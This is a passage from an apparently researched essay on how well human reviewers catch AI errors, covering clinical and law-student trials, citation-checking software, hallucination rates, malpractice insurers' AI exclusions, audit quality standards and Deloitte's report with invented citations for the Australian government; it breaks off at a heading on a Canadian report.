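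How dangerous wrong advice looks depends a lot on the denominator. Chanda's doctors gave up a right answer for a wrong one 17 times, which was 35% of the times this could have happened but only 2% of all 736 decisions. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which introduces an AI tool and a randomised trial of it, reports that pathologists were led into error by adopting a wrong AI answer in 0.2% of observations. Because that is a share of all observations, it could mean that the pathologists were careful or that the tool was seldom wrong. The overall figure matters to patients, but judging whether review works requires knowing what happened when the tool was wrong.

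Several trials leave it unclear whether a doctor using AI does better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark paper on AI second opinions, summarises three of them. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In their 2025 trial, GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about treatment, but doctors with GPT-4 did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) compared an AI that gave its opinion before the doctor with one that gave it afterwards. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but did not reliably beat the AI alone.

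A reviewer who accepts some of the AI's errors and overrules some of its correct answers can easily fail to improve accuracy. The reviewer may still be worth having for a different reason, which is that someone is then accountable for the result.

### Law students with AI

The main legal trials used students. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave law students realistic assignments to complete with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a research tool that retrieves legal sources before it answers. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports that the trial had 127 students and six assignments. On four of the six, o1-preview improved quality by roughly 10% to 28% and Vincent AI by 8% to 15%. The gains were mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and the evidence of better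 accuracy was mixed.

The students' work contained 11 hallucinations when they used o1-preview and three when they used Vincent AI. Schwarcz and colleagues concluded that Vincent AI did not add to the number of hallucinations. If the students divided evenly among the three conditions, they used each tool for about 250 assignments, so most of those assignments contained no hallucinations. These counts include only the errors left in the finished work. They can't be used to calculate a catch rate because they leave out any errors the students noticed and deleted.

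A 2026 follow-up by four Minnesota professors, including Schwarcz, tested whether AI weakens lawyers' own reasoning. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that about 100 students took part. Those who used AI to summarise an unfamiliar area of law did 50% to 70% better on that task than those who did not. Everyone then applied the law to a client's problem without AI, and the group that had used AI earlier still did better, which the researchers had not expected. This is encouraging for review, because a lawyer who understands the law is more likely to notice when a brief misstates it.

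According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, all the students had 20 minutes in the last stage to revise their own memos with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a task closer to what a reviewer does. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. Students who had written a good analysis evidently could not always tell which of the AI's changes to reject, at least when rushed.

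Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, got a better result. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check whether the paperwork justifies one. The researchers had 66 law students check real debt-collection files against seven legal requirements, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant that made a recommendation on each requirement and highlighted the passages it relied on. The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster. They caught most of its mistakes. On six of the seven requirements, they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though the difference was not statistically significant.

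The highlighted passages seem to have protected these students, whereas the cited sources misled Chanda's dermatologists. This is probably because the students only had to see whether a highlighted line contained the date of the last payment, while the dermatologists had to judge whether a textbook passage applied to the patient. Checking whether a legal case exists is like the students' task, but deciding whether it supports the argument is more like the dermatologists'.

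These trials tested doctors and law students, so applying their results to accountants takes some guesswork. A preparer who compares the figures on an AI-drafted tax return with the client's bank statements is in roughly the law students' position and should catch most errors. An auditor judging whether an AI system's estimate of unpaid debts is reasonable has no line in a document to check it against, so I expect the auditor would be much easier to mislead.

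### No second human reader

None of these trials had a second professional review what the first had approved. They therefore measure how well one person checks an AI system's work, as a solo practitioner would, but do not measure how much a second reviewer at a firm would add.

This gap is serious because the benefit of a second reader depends on whether the two readers miss the same errors. In the earlier calculation, a second reader who missed the same errors as the first added little. Chanda's results make such overlap more plausible, since whatever made a source look convincing to one doctor would probably work on another. The evidence from nurses and laboratory image searches is relevant to how much effort a second checker makes, but the errors in those tasks did not come from an AI system that writes persuasively.

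A suitable experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give partners briefs with planted fabrications and tell half the partners that an associate had already checked the citations.

### Software that checks citations

Software could replace the second reader. To test this, *Who Checks the Citations?* assembled 1,300 short passages and ran the software on 390 of them. A thousand passages came from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, which were very unlikely to contain AI errors. The researchers added errors to half of these passages, ranging from nonexistent cases to quotations with a word or two changed. The other 300 were statements of what a case had decided, written by AI models and mostly wrong. The software had to mark the faulty text and leave the rest alone.

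| Software | Errors it caught | Flags that were correct | False flags in a sound brief with 20 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no search | 58% | 37% | about 6 |
| GPT-5 with legal and web search | 84% | 41% | about 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same search | 67% | 17% | about 21 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and search | 63% | 76% | about 1 |

The last column is a rough estimate based on the overall mix of sound and faulty citations in the collection. A tool can flag a quotation or page number as well as a case, so it can raise more flags than the brief has citations.

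Eight false flags may be tolerable. At three minutes each, a lawyer needs 24 minutes to check them, compared with an hour for all 20 citations. But a lawyer who keeps finding nothing wrong may stop checking. Claude Code avoids most of these false flags, but it misses more than a third of the errors.

Many false flags arise because free databases are incomplete. The test included 132 genuine citations missing from CourtListener, a large free collection of court opinions. Gemini flagged 66% of them as wrong and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A lawyer who subscribes to Westlaw can usually find out quickly whether a flagged citation is genuine, but a solo practitioner without a subscription may not be able to. Page references have the same problem. GPT-5 found 52.8% of the wrong ones, better than the 18% Liu and colleagues gave in their earlier summary but still poor.

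Some of the other failures look easier to fix. In 37% of the invented cases, mismatched names and altered quotations that GPT-5 missed, it had reached its 30-step limit before getting to the citation. However, the typical passage had only two citations, and the longest brief in the collection had more than a thousand. The software also found over ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as a wrong volume number.

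Checking whether a case supports an argument is harder. Demir took 5,314 passages from court opinions, removed the description of what a cited case had decided, and asked AI models to choose the right description from a list. For 1,670 passages, the list didn't include the right description, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six generative models, including small recent ones such as GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose a wrong description for 38% to 86% of those passages. The models ran on low reasoning settings or had none, so larger models that think for longer might do better.

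Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, made the same mistake in only 30% of cases, but it also answered "none of these" for 26% of the passages where the right description was available. When Demir accepted the best generative model's answer only if a decision model agreed, the number of wrong citations fell by half, but more items went to a person.

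Combining different kinds of software is probably better than adding more of the same kind. In one example in Demir, all six generative models picked the same wrong description, while three of the four decision models rejected it. The lawyer in Noland, who had several chatbots check one another's work, might have done better with a different type of tool, and would certainly have done better with a legal database.

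### How often AI still invents authority

Liu and colleagues found that the free version of ChatGPT got around 25% of its citations wrong when it ran on GPT-3.5. The best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 got 1.23% wrong, but the rate rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. These figures count only cases that do not exist or whose name does not match the citation, so they leave out real cases that the model misdescribed.

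Tools that retrieve legal texts before answering still make unsupported claims. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight research systems on European data-protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support. One of the best systems, which used GPT-5, got only 1.5% of its claims about data protection wrong, but its answers contained 18 claims on average, so 20% of them had at least one error. Questions that rested on a false assumption were particularly likely to produce errors. This is a problem for lawyers, who often ask for authority for whatever position their client needs, even though none may exist.

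Unsupported claims include more than fabricated citations, and none of the eight systems is a commercial product like those in the older tests that Demir cites.

Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so fabrication rates are probably lower now, especially for people who pay for a good tool. This is consistent with Charlotin's explanation for the falling number of new cases in his database. But the fabrication rate rose between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, so a new model doesn't necessarily invent fewer cases than the last.

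### Whether better models make the second reader unnecessary

If AI systems rarely invent cases, paying a second person to check for invented ones may become a waste of money. The opposing argument is that rare errors are more dangerous because people stop expecting them.

Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) make the strongest version of the second argument in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*. They model how an AI system might produce sound legal analysis and then switch to fabrication, particularly when asked about an unsettled point of law. A lawyer who checks the first few paragraphs and finds them accurate would relax just before the error. Their model drastically simplifies one component of an AI system, and they have no data on how lawyers behave. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, but the study had no comparison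 group without that reassuring start.

Complacency is mainly a threat to offices that check well now. Suppose an AI system fabricates 2% of its citations and a lawyer catches 80% of the fabrications, so that 0.4% of citations are fabricated and reach the court. If a better system fabricates only 0.4%, no more than that can reach the court even if the lawyer stops checking. But for a lawyer who catches 99% of fabrications, slipping to 95% would be enough to cancel the same improvement.

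This assumes that the remaining errors are no harder to find, which may not be true. GPT-3.5 mostly cited famous cases, which later courts had typically cited more than 500 times. For GPT-4o, the typical figure was as low as 105. A partner might notice something odd about an invented landmark case but wouldn't expect to recognize an obscure one. Newer models also put more citations in each document.

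The time needed to find each error rises as errors become rarer. If 2% of citations are fabricated and each lookup takes three minutes, a lawyer finds one fabrication for every two and a half hours of checking. At 0.1%, it takes 50 hours. Few people would stay alert that long, and few clients would pay for it, but an automated database search does not depend on sustained attention.

Better technology can therefore largely replace the second reader for catching invented cases, provided that the office runs the search. It is less reliable at catching real cases that do not support the argument, which are already common in Charlotin's database. GPT-5 with search missed about a sixth of these errors in *Who Checks the Citations?*, so for now somebody who knows the law still needs to read the case.

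### From the laboratory to a partner's desk

The medical trials probably overstate how readily lawyers would accept cases invented by AI, because a lawyer can look up any citation, while a doctor who doubts a diagnosis usually cannot look up the right answer for that patient. The comparison is much closer for real cases that the AI misdescribes.

The error rates were also unrealistically high. One group of doctors in Pakistan received recommendations that were wrong half the time, and 30% of the later suggestions in Dratsch's study were wrong. People who see that many errors are fairly likely to become suspicious, whereas a law partner may read fifty sound briefs before seeing a bad one.

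Chanda's doctors also had the advantage of writing down their own answer before they saw the AI's. A partner usually starts from the finished draft. Noting the two or three leading cases on the point before opening the brief might help the partner, though none of these trials tested that. The participants also knew that the advice came from AI. A partner who receives a brief from a trusted associate may not know which parts a chatbot wrote, and may be judging the associate's reliability more than the text.

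The legal trials broke work into neat pieces, which rarely happens in practice. In a comment on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), one of the Minnesota researchers called this structure "quite artificial" and accepted that it might partly explain why AI helped. The students in the trials lacked a partner's experience, but they also had no licence at risk, so it is hard to know whether partners would do better or worse.

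Reviewers' time and instructions may matter more than any of these factors. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 real requests for default judgment in Los Angeles. The court had rejected none of them on the requirements studied, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The court's attorneys spent about four minutes on each file. The students who worked without AI were beginners with 80 minutes of training, but they had a checklist and up to ten minutes per file, and they rejected 73% of the files with defects that serious.

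## What malpractice insurers see, ask and exclude

A law firm can give its reviewers a checklist and enough time to use it. Nobody can require a solo practitioner to have either, except perhaps a malpractice insurer, which has to pay when the work goes wrong. But an insurer can't require anything of a lawyer who has no policy.

### Who has cover

Only Oregon and Idaho require lawyers in private practice to carry malpractice insurance. No state has joined them since Idaho's rule took effect in 2018, according to *The Malpractice Insurance Dilemma*, TalksOnLaw's updated interview with the law professor Leslie Levin. Levin points out that Canada, Australia, England and most other European countries also require coverage.

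Illinois has the most recent figures, because lawyers there must state each year whether they have malpractice insurance. In 2025, 36.2% of solo practitioners had none, down from 39.1% in 2020, according to the ARDC. The share was 6.8% in firms of two to ten lawyers and 3.8% in firms of more than 100. Solo practitioners make up about a quarter of the state's lawyers in private practice but 71% of the uninsured ones.

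Figures for other states are older. A California working group found in 2019 that 39% of solo lawyers had no malpractice insurance, and the Minnesota State Bar Association's *Practicing law without liability insurance* (2019) gives 28% for Washington, from a 2017 survey. The Texas survey that found 63% is at least 17 years old.

Cost explains only part of why some lawyers go uninsured. *Lawyers Going Bare and Clients Going Blind* (Levin 2016) used surveys of lawyers in New Mexico, Arizona and Connecticut. According to Susan Fortney's review in Jotwell, uninsured lawyers in New Mexico mentioned cost more than any other reason, yet 40.8% of them had never applied for a policy. Minimum cover cost around $3,000 a year. Some of these lawyers worked without an office or staff and may have been unable to pay. Many others said they could afford a policy and would buy one if the state required it.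 Some thought insurance would attract lawsuits.

Many uninsured solo lawyers in Illinois told the ARDC that their kind of practice carried little risk of malpractice liability. Some are probably right. In many states, for example, a convicted client who sues their defence lawyer must first prove their own innocence. But a lawyer who is unlikely to be sued can still do a client a lot of harm.

Clients of uninsured lawyers usually lose the chance to sue for malpractice. Levin reports that experienced malpractice lawyers almost never take these cases, because they are paid a share of the winnings and expect there to be no money to collect.

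Doctors are somewhat more likely than lawyers to have cover. In 2014 the American Medical Association counted 18 states that required malpractice insurance or had another way to compensate patients, according to Claims Journal (2014). In Georgia, where acupuncturists were the only health professionals required to have insurance, just under 8% of licensed doctors had no policy, Insurance Journal (2014) reported. The most comparable Illinois figure is 12.5%, for all lawyers in private practice, so the professions differ less than the figures for solo lawyers suggest. However, a doctor usually needs a policy to get hospital privileges, while a lawyer can appear in court without one. Most states don't require accountants to have insurance either, and nobody seems to publish how many sole practitioners go without it.

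### What insurers ask

Levin (2016), in *Regulators at the Margins*, interviewed insurance executives, risk-management lawyers and insured lawyers, and concluded that malpractice insurers regulate solo and small-firm lawyers only in limited ways. Application forms have some influence because lawyers may adopt engagement letters and conflict-checking systems when insurers ask about them. An ARDC official pointed out in ISBA's *The ARDC's proactive program for better practice management* that uninsured lawyers don't go through this application process. Illinois requires them to complete an online self-assessment instead.

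Levin found that title insurers, which protect property buyers against defects in ownership, regulate some lawyers much more effectively than malpractice insurers do. This is probably because title insurers often use lawyers as agents and can inspect those agents' files and accounts. A malpractice insurer could similarly ask to see the research behind two or three briefs before each renewal, but an hour or two of a reviewer's time would cost a fair part of a $3,000 premium.

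Solo practitioners have objected to the idea of closer oversight by insurers. MyShingle's *As If Solos & Smalls Weren't Regulated Enough* (2016) complained that small firms were already losing business to nonlawyer providers that face fewer rules and lower compliance costs. The objection is stronger now that chatbots can compete for the same clients. Oregon has partly addressed it by requiring licensed paralegals to carry the same malpractice cover as lawyers.

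Many insurers have started asking law firms supplementary questions about AI, even where the application form doesn't yet mention it, according to Eileen Garczynski, a broker who surveys insurers each year (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*). Another broker, Sean Burke, described the questions as largely a "check-the-box inquiry" in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*. He expected firms without written AI protocols to lose the best terms within 12 to 18 months. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, discuss a report that raises the possibility of premiums based on the quality of a firm's AI governance.

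Rewarding written protocols may not do much good, since Butler Snow had one and a partner broke it. Insurers also can't easily verify a solo practitioner's answers on a form. ALPS, which insures solo practitioners, tells them that each is "a single point of failure" with no partner to consult, and asking about their procedures does not give them a partner.

### What insurers see

The main evidence on AI claims comes from a survey of 13 insurers that Garczynski conducted and the broker EPIC published in 2026. Seven said AI-related claims had increased over the past year. In earlier surveys, insurers had worried about AI but had not seen claims. Eight of the 13 also reported more claims of all kinds, after five years of relative stability.

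The survey does not show how many AI claims there were or what they cost. It counts an insurer whose claims rose from zero to two the same as one whose claims rose from 20 to 60. A "claim" can also be a notice of something that might lead to a demand for money, and most claims end without the insurer paying the client anything. A firm that reports a sanctions order to its insurer as a precaution may therefore add to the total even if the client never complains.

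Snape cites a survey in which 69% of legal professionals used generative AI for work, up from 31% a year earlier. If the number of users more than doubles, AI-related claims should too, even if each user is as careful as before.

The results are also weak evidence about small practices. The 13 insurers cover more than 80% of the Am Law 200, the country's highest-earning law firms, and these firms' largest claims mostly come from deals. *More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that only one of 15 claims above $100 million seems to have involved litigation. Trusts and estates were among the three most frequent sources of claims for 77% of the insurers. An opponent may notice an invented case within weeks, but a badly drafted will can go unnoticed until the client dies, so the AI claims that insurers have seen so far may just be the ones that surface quickly.

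Nobody seems to have run a similar survey of insurers that specialise in solo practitioners, but older figures show how often small firms face claims of any kind. Each year, about 3.75 of every 100 lawyers in firms of up to five lawyers report a claim, compared with 0.75 in large firms, according to the book by Kritzer and Vidmar that Levin reviewed. Part of this gap arises because large firms put several lawyers on each case.

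In Oregon, where every lawyer in private practice has malpractice cover, 12 of every 100 lawyers report a claim each year. Reporting a claim there does not raise the lawyer's premium. If lawyers elsewhere make mistakes at a similar rate, insurers of small firms may hear about only a third as many problems per lawyer as Oregon's fund does. An insurer that raises premiums after a claim gives lawyers a reason to keep quiet about errors they might be able to fix.

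### What the exclusions say

Brokers told Insurance Insider US in May 2026 that most professional liability policies still do not mention AI. A fabricated citation should count as ordinary negligence under such a policy, since malpractice cover typically pays for missed deadlines and ignorance of the law. Some insurers have begun to set sub-limits, which cap what they pay for AI-related claims. A policy with a $1 million general limit might, for instance, pay at most $100,000 for them.

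Among other insurers, Hamilton introduced an AI exclusion in 2024, and Berkley followed in 2025 with one it calls "absolute". According to Rough Notes' *AI exclusions*, AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE also have restrictions.

Berkley's exclusion, which National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints in full, removes cover for claims that arise because anyone at all, not just the policyholder, developed, deployed or used AI, or is alleged to have done so. Its examples include generating content with AI, failing to detect content that a third party made with AI, and having inadequate AI policies or training.

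Hamilton's wording is narrower in that it applies only to generative AI. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes it as excluding claims "in any way involving" such systems. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a very similar exclusion from an actual policy. That exclusion is limited to use by "the insured", but it also removes cover for the cost of defending a claim.

The table shows how these wordings would probably apply to a client's malpractice suit. No court has yet ruled on them in a leading case, so the answers are predictions.

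| What the lawyer did | Berkley's exclusion | Exclusion for generative AI used by the insured |
|---|---|---|
| Filed a brief with a case that her chatbot invented | No cover | No cover |
| Signed a freelancer's brief, unaware that the freelancer had used a chatbot | No cover | Probably covered, unless the policy also insures the freelancer |
| Failed to supervise an associate who used a chatbot | No cover | Probably no cover, because the policy normally insures the associate too |
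| Relied on software that predicts which cases are relevant but writes no text | Possibly no cover | Covered |
| Missed a deadline and also cited an invented case | Insurer may have to defend the whole suit | Insurer may have to defend the whole suit |

The second and third rows matter most for supervision. Berkley's exclusion would apply to a lawyer who never used a chatbot and whose only mistake was failing to notice that someone else had. It therefore removes cover for the kind of mistake that second readers make. Read literally, it could also apply to a lawyer who relied on an AI citation checker that missed an error, since the checker is itself AI.

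Policyholders have some good arguments. Courts interpret exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. Many policies require the insurer to defend an entire suit if any part of it might be covered, which explains the last row. Courts may also refuse to apply an exclusion so broad that it leaves almost nothing insured. That argument gets stronger as lawyers use AI for more of their work.

A lawyer could also argue that her failure to check the case, not the chatbot, caused the loss. This argument would be hard to win. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, notes that courts take "arising out of" to require only a causal connection, and Berkley's exclusion also applies to failures to detect AI content. If a suit is only about an invented case, the lawyer will probably have to pay for the suit herself.

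An insurer might refuse to pay even without an exclusion. Burke and Crawford suggest that the insurer could argue that a lawyer who files unverified AI output has not provided a professional service at all. That argument seems weak, because malpractice insurance is meant to cover professional tasks done badly, and lawyers were citing cases they had not read long before chatbots existed.

A new exclusion is more dangerous for lawyers than for many businesses because malpractice policies usually cover claims made during the policy year. An exclusion added at renewal could remove cover for a brief filed the year before. Policyholder Pulse points out that other companies may be able to fall back on older general liability policies, which cover events that happened while the policies were in force.

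### General liability is a different policy

These exclusions are separate from three standard forms that took effect in January 2026, although some reports confuse them. The forms come from the Insurance Services Office, which writes model wording that insurers may adopt. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, which pays when, for example, a visitor slips in the office. They let insurers exclude bodily injury, property damage or certain harms such as defamation when these arise from generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, but nobody yet knew how many would use them.

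A client who loses a lawsuit because of an invented case suffers a financial loss, which these policies generally don't cover anyway. The forms could matter more to a company that sells medical advice from a chatbot. If a customer follows bad advice and is hurt, the company might claim on its general or product liability policy, but one of the three forms removes product cover for bodily injury caused by generative AI.

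### Doctors and accountants

Brokers told Insurance Insider US that they had also seen broad AI exclusions on policies for medical facilities. The stakes are higher there because a claim could easily exceed what the clinic could pay by itself, for example if an AI system left an allergy out of a patient's notes and the patient was seriously injured. However, Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions in Utah, has malpractice cover for the system itself, and insurers such as Armilla and Munich Re sell policies specifically for AI risks.

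No insurer seems to have announced an AI exclusion specifically for accountants, but Berkley and Hamilton wrote theirs for professional liability policies in general, so either could add its exclusion to an accountant's policy. An underwriter told Insurance Insider US that insurers were asking financial firms how much of their AI output reaches customers. When an accountant drafts tax returns with AI, nearly all of the output reaches clients.

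### Court fines and software vendors

Malpractice insurance compensates clients for their losses, and even generous policies typically exclude fines, penalties and sanctions. If insurers paid court fines, the fines would deter hardly anyone. The lawyer in Noland therefore probably had to pay the $10,000 fine himself. The largest fine known to Testudo, a company that arranges AI liability insurance, was $110,000.

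Insurers are more willing to help a lawyer defend her licence. ISBA Mutual's *Illinois Lawyer Malpractice Insurance* offers up to $25,000 in defence costs if someone complains to the ARDC. It also offers solo practitioners a policy with no deductible, which removes one of their few financial reasons to be careful. The fine is then one of the few direct costs the lawyer still bears, and none of it compensates the client.

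The companies that make the software usually don't pay either. Testudo told Insurance Insider US that clients do not sue legal AI vendors for negligence because the vendors' contracts transfer liability to the law firm, on the reasoning that the firm reviews the output before anyone else relies on it. Testudo sells insurance against this kind of risk, so it has an interest in stressing the problem, but its account fits the disclaimer that Webb had read before his firm filed its letter in Hill v. Workday. Crawford advises policyholders to look for gaps in these contracts. Solo practitioners who accept a vendor's terms on a website can't negotiate them, though a large firm may be able to get better ones.

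### Whether exclusions make lawyers more careful

One argument for AI exclusions is that they make an insured lawyer pay for her own mistakes again. In the earlier example, a check costs $400 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 loss by 0.8 percentage points. If the client can always recover whatever the lawyer owns, the check saves her nothing under full cover, but under an exclusion it saves a lawyer with $60,000 an average of $480, so she ought to do it. She has even more reason to check if the exclusion also removes cover for defence costs.

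But the exclusion only changes how lawyers behave if they have more than $50,000 to lose. Clients of less wealthy lawyers get no extra care and lose the insurance that would have compensated them.

A worse side effect of exclusions is that they could give a lawyer who makes a mistake a reason to hide that she used AI, because her cover may depend on it. Judges, by contrast, reduce penalties for lawyers who promptly admit using AI.

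A large deductible for AI errors would avoid much of this. The lawyer would pay the first $10,000, say, and the insurer the rest. The lawyer would then have a reason to check the AI's work, and the client would still get most of the money. The insurer would also still have a reason to ask about checking, which it wouldn't if it excluded AI errors.

Exclusions are still too rare to have had much effect. Garczynski told Snape that insurers have plenty of capacity, which makes it harder for any one of them to impose unpopular terms. Long relationships with corporate clients have also held insurers back, according to Insurance Insider US. Haynes Boone stresses that policy wording is negotiable, but a solo practitioner who pays $3,000 a year has much less bargaining power than a firm that pays millions. If exclusions spread, small practices will probably find them harder to refuse.

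Clients would have trouble finding out that their lawyer's policy excludes claims involving AI. In Illinois, anyone can look up on the ARDC's website whether a lawyer has malpractice insurance, but a lawyer whose policy excludes every claim involving AI would still be listed as insured.

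## Accounting: inspections of audit firms and errors in delivered reports

Accounting is the best place to look for evidence of how often a firm's internal review fails. Audit regulators send inspectors to read the files, whereas a malpractice insurer has to rely on a solo lawyer's own account of how she checks her citations. The inspectors choose most audits before anyone has complained, so their results, unlike sanctions orders, cover good work as well as bad.

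### The quality control standards

QC 1000, the new American standard on quality control at firms that audit listed companies, takes effect on December 15, 2026. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) wrote it to replace standards that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) had developed decades earlier (SEC, 2024). The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, approved the change. A firm must list what could go wrong with its audits, adopt measures against each risk, test them and fix those that fail. It must also evaluate the whole system every year and report the result to the PCAOB. Key staff must certify the evaluation, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*. This makes it harder for partners to leave quality control to one another, as Schneyer feared they did in law firms.

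The PCAOB delayed the standard, QC 1000, by a year (SEC, 2025) and then softened it. The SEC approved the softer version on November 2 (Bramwell, 2026). The PCAOB (2026) dropped a requirement that the largest firms have an outside check on their quality control. It also exempted firms that register but do no audits under its rules, and it let firms give quality control roles to outsiders, which should help very small practices.

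Another amendment matters more for AI. When a firm finds a fault in one audit, it now has to look for the same fault in others only if the fault left the conclusion without enough evidence or could have made it wrong. A tool that misreads one client's leases will probably misread the next client's too, whereas people make different mistakes with different clients, and the repeated error could do much more harm in the second audit than it did in the first.

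The PCAOB's rules on supervision are also written for work done by people. The partner in charge must tell team members what to do, review what they produce and have them report problems. Software that extracts figures from contracts is not a team member, so the rules do not settle how much of the software's output the partner must read. The engagement quality reviewer concentrates on the team's main judgements and may never see that output. CalCPA, a California accountants' society, notes that the PCAOB's separate amendments on technology-assisted analysis do not cover how firms govern AI tools. Firms assume that the older standards allow them to use AI if they validate it properly.

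American accountants follow the AICPA's quality management standards for audits of private companies and for lighter engagements called reviews and compilations. The standards took effect on December 15, 2025, according to the SEC, and firms have a year from then to complete their first evaluation. A sole practitioner may fill every role in the system herself, but she still has to write down the risks and her responses to them. She may not inspect an engagement she worked on, so she needs an outsider to inspect her finished work, which no bar regulator requires of a solo lawyer.

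The AICPA's standards require a second reader before delivery only when a law or regulation requires one or the firm decides that the risk justifies one. In a one-person practice, the person who did the work makes that decision.

### What inspectors have found about AI

In 2024, the PCAOB's staff asked accounting firms, mostly larger ones, how they used generative AI, as Going Concern reported. The firms used it mainly for administration and research, such as drafting memos and summarising accounting policies. Those answers are now out of date, and the PCAOB does not seem to have published any inspection findings on AI since. Board member Christina Ho said in November 2025 that the PCAOB had fallen behind on technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025).

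In 2024, Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) asked the six largest audit firms how they approved and monitored the software their auditors used. The FRC's *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025) reports that all six tested tools before releasing them, though some had no written policy for doing so, and some older tools had never gone through formal approval. The firms did much less checking after release. None formally measured whether a tool made audits better or worse, and they counted users mostly to manage software licences. They generally relied on controls such as blocking unauthorised downloads rather than checking that teams used only approved tools.

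The firms told the FRC that AI brought risks their approval process might not cover, and that they planned to add checks for it. They were already using some AI tools in audits. (The FRC's web version of the review carries a warning that an AI tool converted it from PDF and that no human verified the result.)

In March 2026 the regulator, the FRC, published advice on these risks in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*. It suggests that a reviewer may need to form an independent view, for instance by listing a company's main risks before reading the AI's list. Chanda's dermatologists did much the same when they answered each question before seeing the AI's answer. The guidance also accepts that firms may review less when a tool has done well in testing and staff know how to use it. This is reasonable for a firm that has run the tests. But the FRC wrote for the central technical teams of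 audit firms. A sole practitioner who subscribes to the same kind of tool has no such team and may have only the vendor's claims about how well it works.

According to Barbour (2026), in *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*, inspectors had seen hardly any audits that relied on generative AI, and the guidance was not a response to bad audits. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), published in July, reports only limited use of generative AI in the audits inspectors examined, although some firms now use it to perform audit procedures and write the documentation. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms control it. Until then, inspections cannot show how often auditors catch an AI system's mistakes.

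The same annual review does show how well ordinary review works. The inspectors judged that 83% of the 103 audits they examined at the six largest firms needed no more than limited improvements. At smaller firms, six of 13 (46%) met that standard. When firms looked for the causes of poor audits, they often found that senior reviewers had become involved too late or were too close to the detail to question the audit as a whole.

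The gap between large and smaller firms disappears in simpler work. Professional bodies, which inspect audits of private companies, charities and pension schemes, were satisfied with 92% of audits in both groups. Their standards may be lower than the FRC's, but the result still suggests that a large firm's extra layers help most when the audit is difficult. The smaller group includes firms as big as Grant Thornton, so neither comparison is much evidence about an accountant working alone.

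### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The best-known AI errors by an accounting firm were in consulting reports. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the computer system that helps enforce the conditions on welfare payments. The contract was worth A$440,000, according to Accounting Times. The final report, dated July 4, 2025, credited the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford with two books she never wrote and cited one of them on five pages. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, Fortune (2025) reported.

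Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors because the report attributed unfamiliar works to his colleagues. The Australian Financial Review questioned Deloitte and the department on August 22, seven weeks after the date on the report. The department had evidently noticed nothing wrong.

Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025). The team had agreed with the client to use AI to analyse computer code. After the analysis, it also used AI for two "publishing related tasks", which were to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The team gave the software its full list of sources. Everyone on the team had received training, and the firm's policy was to compare AI output with the original sources. Deloitte wrote that this review had corrected some errors but had not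 identified all of them.

The team's own comparison of the output with its sources therefore failed. Deloitte did not mention anyone outside the team reading the citations before delivery. Looking up every cited book would have shown that two did not exist, so the team probably checked only some of them, or judged them by how they looked. The invented titles resembled real blog posts by Crawford. The errors also came late in the process, and people who think they are checking punctuation may not expect the content to have changed. The false citations in Johnson v. Dunn came late too, when a partner added them to a finished draft.

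After the newspaper called, Deloitte rechecked the report and found more errors. It then ran a comprehensive review under its chief risk officer. Like Butler Snow, it had people who could do a thorough check but used them only after an outsider found the problem.

Letters published by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that the department was also angry that Deloitte had apologised for what it called poorly transcribed citations without saying that AI had caused them. Deloitte admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients when it uses AI. The department demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract price, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. It maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected.

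### The Canadian report

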